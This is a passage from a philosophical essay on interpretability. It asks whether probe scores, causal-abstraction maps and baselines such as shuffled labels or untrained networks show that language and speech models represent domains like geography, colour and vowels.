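They first used the task with two pairs of objects, where each object was a list of four random numbers. When the map was a rotation, accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell sharply in the third layer of the trained network. With the more flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map also scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because an untrained network doesn't solve the task.

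They also tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same or the opposite order the second time. Flexible maps scored 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage. The score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's ability at the task.

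In these cases, much of the success must come from the map. An untrained model cannot complete the sentences, so if it gives the right answers after a swap, that ability came from training the map. Probes with hidden layers raised the same worry, and Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. Let p, q and r each mean that a certain pair of objects matches. "(p and q) or (q and r)" is logically equivalent to "q and (p or r)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network to follow the first formula and another to follow the second, and then tested the second layer of each network for both formulas.

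| Network follows | Tested for | Rotation (%) | Flexible map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | the same formula | about 100 | near 100 |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | q and (p or r) | about 75 | near 100 |
| q and (p or r) | the same formula | about 100 | near 100 |
| q and (p or r) | (p and q) or (q and r) | about 65 | near 100 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while the flexible maps barely distinguished the two. This is good evidence for preferring rotations in these networks. But the researchers had trained the networks to keep each variable in its own set of units, which is the easiest case for a rotation. Other networks may store information in ways that no rotation can separate. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers who allow non-linear maps have no principled way to limit their complexity.

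The flexible maps failed on one algorithm for the task with two pairs. The algorithm's only variable is a copy of the first object, and accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for every kind of map. The theorem suggests that a suitable map should exist, so the researchers looked for the reason. A map trained on only 1,000 examples fitted them with over 99 per cent accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples, accuracy didn't exceed 55 per cent even on the training examples.

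The trained network seems to have nearly discarded the information about the first object. Among inputs with the same matching pairs, the closest two third-layer states were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different matching pairs. No two states were identical, so the first object could still be recovered in principle, but only with an extraordinarily precise map.

### Accepting the result and asking for more

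Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and its consequence that a network implements every algorithm for its task if any map is allowed. They hold that explaining something causally means showing how one could control it and what would happen if things were different. The maps the theorem describes do both, because a researcher who has one can change one variable at a time and get exactly the effects the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

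Geiger and colleagues argue that we usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as explain the behaviour we have already seen. Suppose a child can solve the task with two pairs when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. If the child has learned a general algorithm for comparing relations, we can expect them to solve it with arrows pointing up and down too. We have no reason to expect this if the algorithm matches the child's brain only through a gerrymandered map. Geiger and colleagues also mention an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a language model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

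They support their view that the maps are gerrymandered by remarking that Sutter and colleagues found the necessary interventions strikingly difficult to identify, and that even reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn them. This is wrong as a general description of the experiments, because reversible networks learned maps that scored 100 per cent on untrained language models and nearly 100 per cent for the wrong formula in the table. The remark is accurate for the algorithm that copies the first object, and for one of five repetitions with the largest language model, in which the search failed on a trained model, possibly because the researchers hadn't tuned the training of the map.

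Another result supports the demand for generalisation. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new but reused the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, a flexible map still scored 100 per cent and a rotation did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently depended on particular names, much as a probe can memorise a label for each word.

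But generalisation isn't always so decisive. In the task with two pairs, the objects were random lists of numbers, so the test objects were new too, yet the flexible map still scored over 80 per cent on the untrained network. Evidently the test has to include new kinds of case, not just new examples of the same kind, and someone has to decide how different they should be.

The two formulas with p, q and r are even harder for this reply to handle, because they give the same answer for every possible input, so a network's answers alone can't show which formula it follows. Further training might reveal this, because a network that already computes "p or r" as a separate step should learn a new task that asks only for "p or r" faster than a network that doesn't. Geiger and colleagues want explanations to predict the effects of further training, so they could count this as evidence.

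Their answer is a problem for anyone who wants exploitation to settle what a network represents. They say that good explanations depend on the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them, and they expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between kinds of system and between tasks. Researchers can work with this, since they can state what they want to predict and choose their maps accordingly. But a philosopher who hoped that the network's own processing would determine which resemblances count now has to say which descriptions of that processing are acceptable, and the fact that the network uses its states doesn't determine which ones are.

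## Do these baselines answer the philosophical objection?

A defender of resemblance can combine the two baselines into a reply to the triviality objection:

1. If a resemblance is trivial, arbitrary labels or untrained networks will produce about the same score.
2. Some trained networks score far above both.
3. So the resemblance in those networks is not trivial.

The argument is valid, and some trained networks do seem to score that well. The Othello network is the best example. Probes of the same kind misclassify fewer than 2 per cent of the squares from the trained network but a quarter from an untrained copy, and nothing guaranteed that result.

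The baselines address only one of the two senses in which resemblance might be trivial. They show that a particular high score was not guaranteed, even though Newman showed that some match is certain to exist. But the objection also says that resemblance is too weak to make one thing a representation of another, and a resemblance that is unlikely to arise by chance can still be too weak. The widths of a tree's rings match the rainfall of past years far better than random widths would, but it takes a further argument to show that the tree represents the weather.

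*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons with randomised networks but calls passing them "a low bar". It also warns against measuring one thing and claiming another, such as reporting that a network computes a concept after finding only that a linear probe can read it. The paper says well-chosen baselines should correct much of this, which is plausible for claims about what a network has learned. But to test the claim that a state represents something, we would need a baseline network that resembles the domain without representing it, and we can't identify one without the theory that is in dispute.

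### How much depends on the comparison?

A trained network can score far above one baseline and barely above another. In Khaous and Wisniewski's study of vowels, the trained models scored 0.90. Nine untrained networks, built from three architectures with three sets of random weights each, had a median score of 0.50, while simple spectral features, which involve no learning, scored 0.85. On a scale from the untrained score to a perfect one, the trained models get 80 per cent of the way and the spectral features 71 per cent. Training therefore seems to add either 0.40 or 0.05, depending on the baseline.

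The choice of items also changes the margin. Phoneticians disagree about how finely to divide vowels, and researchers often merge similar ones. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged 28 English vowel categories into 12, every score went up, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. One strong speech model's margin over its untrained counterparts fell from 0.317 to 0.224, even though the networks themselves had not changed.

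The best answer is that the reply requires only that trained networks reliably score higher than the baselines, whether by 0.3 or 0.2. The ordering is fairly stable for larger sets of vowels. Across random sets of 14 categories, the rankings of the 27 representations had an average correlation of 0.93. With sets of five, the average fell to 0.54, and Spanish, Mandarin and Polish have only about five vowels.

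So the reply still holds, but it supports a narrower conclusion. If a trained network scores much higher than untrained ones, the architecture and the probe didn't produce that score by themselves, but training may not have been necessary either, because a simple description of the input might have scored nearly as well.

### Who decided that latitude counts?

The baselines also presuppose that a researcher has chosen a relation, such as latitude or difference in colour, and scores both the trained and untrained networks on it. If the researcher could invent relations for each network, both would match the domain perfectly and their scores would not differ.

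Newman objected to people who say they rely on structure alone when they also need to name the relation. The score concerns a definite relation, so he would not have objected to it.

Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, replies that the triviality objection confuses two levels. At the mathematical level, one can prove whether two models, each a set of elements with relations, are isomorphic. At the theoretical level, someone claims that certain relations in a map, a painting or a brain mirror certain relations in its target. The mathematics is a guide to what that claim requires, much as the surface story of an allegory is a guide to its deeper meaning. But not every mathematical construction bears on representation, just as not every detail of the story has a deeper meaning.

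Isaac gives an example from arithmetic. Another fraction lies between any two fractions, but no whole number lies between 2 and 3, so the usual order of the fractions differs from that of the whole numbers. One could invent a new order for the fractions that matches the whole numbers, but this wouldn't convince anyone that the usual orders are alike, because the question was about the usual orders. On this view, Putnam made the same mistake when he defined the states of a physical system to fit whatever automaton he liked.

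Real brain research works differently. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells in V1, a part of the cat's brain that receives signals from the eyes. They knew that the wiring carried the layout of the visual scene to V1, but not which features of the scene the cells responded to. They tried light spots and dark spots without success. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's view, and a cell fired. Hubel and Wiesel had assumed that the cells' responses matched some features of the scene, and they had to discover which ones. They could not invent a feature, because only features that reached V1 through the eye could qualify.

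Isaac therefore doesn't need relations that are natural in Lewis's sense. The relations that count are those people accept as candidates before they find the match, and scientific method limits the candidates.

This is a good defence of the researcher who probes for latitude, because geographers defined latitude long before anyone built a language model, so nobody adjusted it to suit the network. It is a weaker defence of a theory of representation, because a network's states can't come to represent latitude just because geographers defined it. Isaac does mention limits that belong to the system itself, which for mental representations come from an animal's physiology, environment and evolution. The equivalents for a network would presumably be its architecture, inputs and training, but a probe's score alone doesn't show that these limits single out latitude.

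### Coincidence or by-product?

Williams points out that even if everyone agrees that latitude or colour is a fair choice, a match could still be explained without the network representing the domain. The match could be a coincidence, as with the frog's brain and the asteroids, or a by-product of the states matching something else that itself matches the domain.

Colour words are Williams's example. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, took language models trained only on text and gave them prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared the resulting activations with CIELAB, a system that gives each colour three coordinates so that colours that look alike are close together. They found a modest but statistically significant match with each of two comparison methods.

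Such a match could come from the way people write. If "turquoise" and "navy" tend to occur in similar sentences, a model that learns these patterns will place its states for the two words close together, and the states will match the colours as a side effect.

A control task that shuffles the colours would rule out coincidence, but not the possibility that the resemblance is a by-product of learning word patterns. Shuffling breaks the match with both the colours and the word patterns, and an untrained network has neither match. A trained model would therefore beat both baselines whether it had learned the structure of the colours or that of the word patterns.

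To illustrate the problem with the four towns, suppose people mention C and D together so often that placing the towns by how often their names appear together would put them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. The network with states at 0, 1, 3 and 4 then scores 1 against the text and 0.80 against the road. If we shuffle the pairing of towns and states, the average score is zero against either, so subtracting this baseline changes neither score.

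### How text can contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how word patterns can produce this kind of match. How often two months occur near each other in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur together, then approximately

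Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ × Pⱼ × C(distance between i and j),

where C is a function of distance alone. A simple word-vector model learns the main patterns of variation in a table of such co-occurrences. When the table depends only on distance around a cycle, those patterns are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair, one sine and one cosine that each complete a single cycle per year, are the coordinates of a circle. The theory therefore predicts that the vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle, and they do, both in simple word vectors and in large language models. Similar reasoning explains why a linear probe can recover historical years and the coordinates of places.

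The months still formed a circle when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, uses static word vectors as a baseline. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to occur with. It is the same in every sentence, and no network processes the text being analysed. Barenholtz trained probes to predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. The probes used either static vectors or the activations of two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B. One set of static vectors averaged the vectors for the words in each name. Another had a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, which removes any doubt about which person or place a name refers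 to.

| | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static vectors, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Static vectors, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 |

The article vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B on years of death and about as well as Pythia on R² for coordinates, although both language models' predictions are much more precise for places. Always guessing the average position of the places in the correct country would give an R² of about 0.96, so a high score doesn't require information about where places are within a country. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions of latitude had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true values, compared with 0.06 for averaged word vectors. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out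 of the probe's training data, every set of vectors and activations predicted the coordinates of places there less accurately than guessing the average.

Static vectors can also pass controls designed to exclude word associations. In one study of emotions, a language model wrote stories about characters' feelings without naming the emotions. Barenholtz used static vectors to classify stories that another researcher had generated from the same instructions, and got the right emotion out of twelve 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing. Stories about grief share vocabulary even if none of them uses the word "grief".

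Barenholtz leaves open the possibility that language models have internal models of the world. Their remaining advantage might come from richer word associations or from something of a different kind, and models much larger than Llama-2-7B may do better. Still, the comparison shows that a network that has learned only word associations can beat both the shuffled-label and random-weight baselines.

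A by-product may still be a representation. Isaac accepts only matches that hold for a reason, such as a mechanism that carries structure from the target to the thing that represents it. Text could be such a mechanism, because the seasons affect what people write, and what they write affects the vectors. A photograph also gets its structure through an intermediary, the light that falls on the film, and it still represents the scene. So besides showing that the match with the world came through text, a critic has to show that the system relies on the match with the text and not on the match with the world.

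Williams proposes adjusting a network's states to match either the world or the text more closely, and seeing which adjustment helps the network more. This requires cases where the world and the text differ. For instance, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, even though Canberra is the capital. In the road example, moving the state for C from 3 to 2 raises the match with the road to 1 and lowers the match with the text to 0.80. If the network then performs better, the match with the road was the one that mattered. This experiment could separate the two explanations, while a comparison with shuffled labels or random weights could not.

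### A network that is right by luck

Even the best baselines only provide evidence about a network, whereas the triviality objection is about what it takes for a network to represent something. If a network had the right structure by luck, baselines could not settle whether it represents anything.

Suppose an engineer generates 100 networks with random weights, and one of them puts the four towns almost exactly at 0, 1, 2 and 4. If none of the other 99 does as well, comparing it with them gives a p-value of 1/100. Chance is still a good explanation for the match, because the engineer chose the best network after seeing the scores. But if resemblance is enough for representation, this network represents the road as well as a trained network with the same states would.

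Accounts based on a system's history disagree about what language models represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, hold that states have meaning of their own only if they stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world. They argue that some language models meet this condition, particularly those fine-tuned with human feedback. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also appeals to a system's history, but concludes that models trained only on text represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. This disagreement about fine-tuned models could remain even if both sides accepted the same activations and probe scores.

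The lucky network might also acquire the right history if the engineer deletes the other 99 and keeps this one because it always names the nearest town correctly. Its match with the road then helps explain why it is still in use. Generating many networks and keeping the one that works is a crude form of training. On Shea's account, as Williams describes it, behaviour can acquire a goal by helping a system to persist. The network might therefore come to represent the road without any change in its states or its score.

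A defender of the baselines can reply that they were meant only as evidence of representation, just as a fever is good evidence of an infection without being the infection itself. This is a fair reply, but doctors know independently what an infection is and why it causes fevers. For a score above the baseline to be evidence of representation, we need a similar account of what representation is and why it would raise the score. The requirement that a system exploit the resemblance could supply that account, since a network that has learned to use a structure will often make that structure easier to read. In that case, the exploitation requirement answers the objection, and the baselines help researchers decide which networks are worth testing for exploitation.

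### Could the baseline be the minimum?

A bolder proposal would make the baseline part of the theory. A state fails to represent a domain if its score is no higher than the baseline, and it misrepresents the domain if its score is higher but imperfect. With a score s, a baseline b and a maximum of 1, the corrected degree is

r = (s − b) / (1 − b).

The state doesn't represent the domain if r is zero or less, misrepresents it if r is between 0 and 1, and represents it accurately if r is 1.

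Gröger and colleagues come closest to this proposal, since their correction for chance gives similarity scores what they call "principled zero points". But they say that similarity has no true scale, and that their corrected scores show only whether there is evidence that networks converge. The proposal extends their method by using zero to mark where representation begins, a question they don't address.

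The proposal has some appeal because the baseline at least gives a reason for drawing the line in a particular place, whereas a fixed minimum of 0.3 or 0.7 seemed arbitrary. With untrained networks as the baseline for vowels, the trained speech models have a corrected degree of about 0.80. The proposal then implies that they represent the vowels with some distortion, which seems about right.

The proposal counts a network as perfectly accurate even if its map is reversed. Suppose a network puts A, B, C and D at 4, 3, 2 and 0, a mirror image of the road, and its later layers treat higher positions as further east. It will send drivers in the wrong direction on every trip, but the correlation between distances is still 1 because all the distances are correct. A newly trained linear probe also scores 1, because its weight takes the opposite sign. The three similarity measures that Khaous and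 Wisniewski compared also cannot detect the reversal when they use ordinary distances, since they depend only on how the items are arranged relative to one another.

We could try to fix this by reading each position directly as a kilometre mark. The predictions are then 4, 3, 2 and 0, and the true values are 0, 1, 2 and 4. The squared errors add up to 36 and the squared deviations of the true values from their mean to 8.75, so

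R² = 1 − 36/8.75 ≈ −3.1.

Random pairings of these positions with the towns score about −1.1 on average. The inverted map scores below this baseline, so the proposal now implies that the map doesn't represent the road at all. Neither measure lets us describe the network in the obvious way, as having a good map but using it backwards.

Whether the map is inverted depends on how the later layers use it. If they treated higher positions as further west, the map would be no more wrong than one with south at the top. The pairwise statistics of text may not determine the orientation either. In the model proposed by Karkada and colleagues, reflecting all the coordinates preserves the distances between places, and therefore the co-occurrences among their names. Other words, such as "northern", could still indicate the correct orientation.

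The proposal also fails when a network inherits structure from its input. An untrained network that receives the kilometre marks already scores 1, so a trained network with a perfect score would have a corrected degree of 0/0.

The vowel study contains a less extreme case. Spectral features describe the sound before any learning, so they are a natural baseline for inherited structure. Polish was the only one of the fifteen languages in which they beat a trained speech model, by 0.047. The proposal would imply that the model represents the vowels of the other fourteen languages but not those of Polish. When Khaous and Wisniewski left out vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds, the deficit shrank to 0.002. Had it shrunk slightly more, the proposal would have implied that the model does represent Polish vowels, even though only the selection of recordings had changed.

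A defender could use untrained networks as the baseline instead, but the theory would then need a reason to prefer them. The choice changes the result for audio codecs (networks trained to compress sound), which scored 0.84. They would count as representing vowels if the minimum were the untrained networks' 0.50, but not if it were the spectral features' 0.85.
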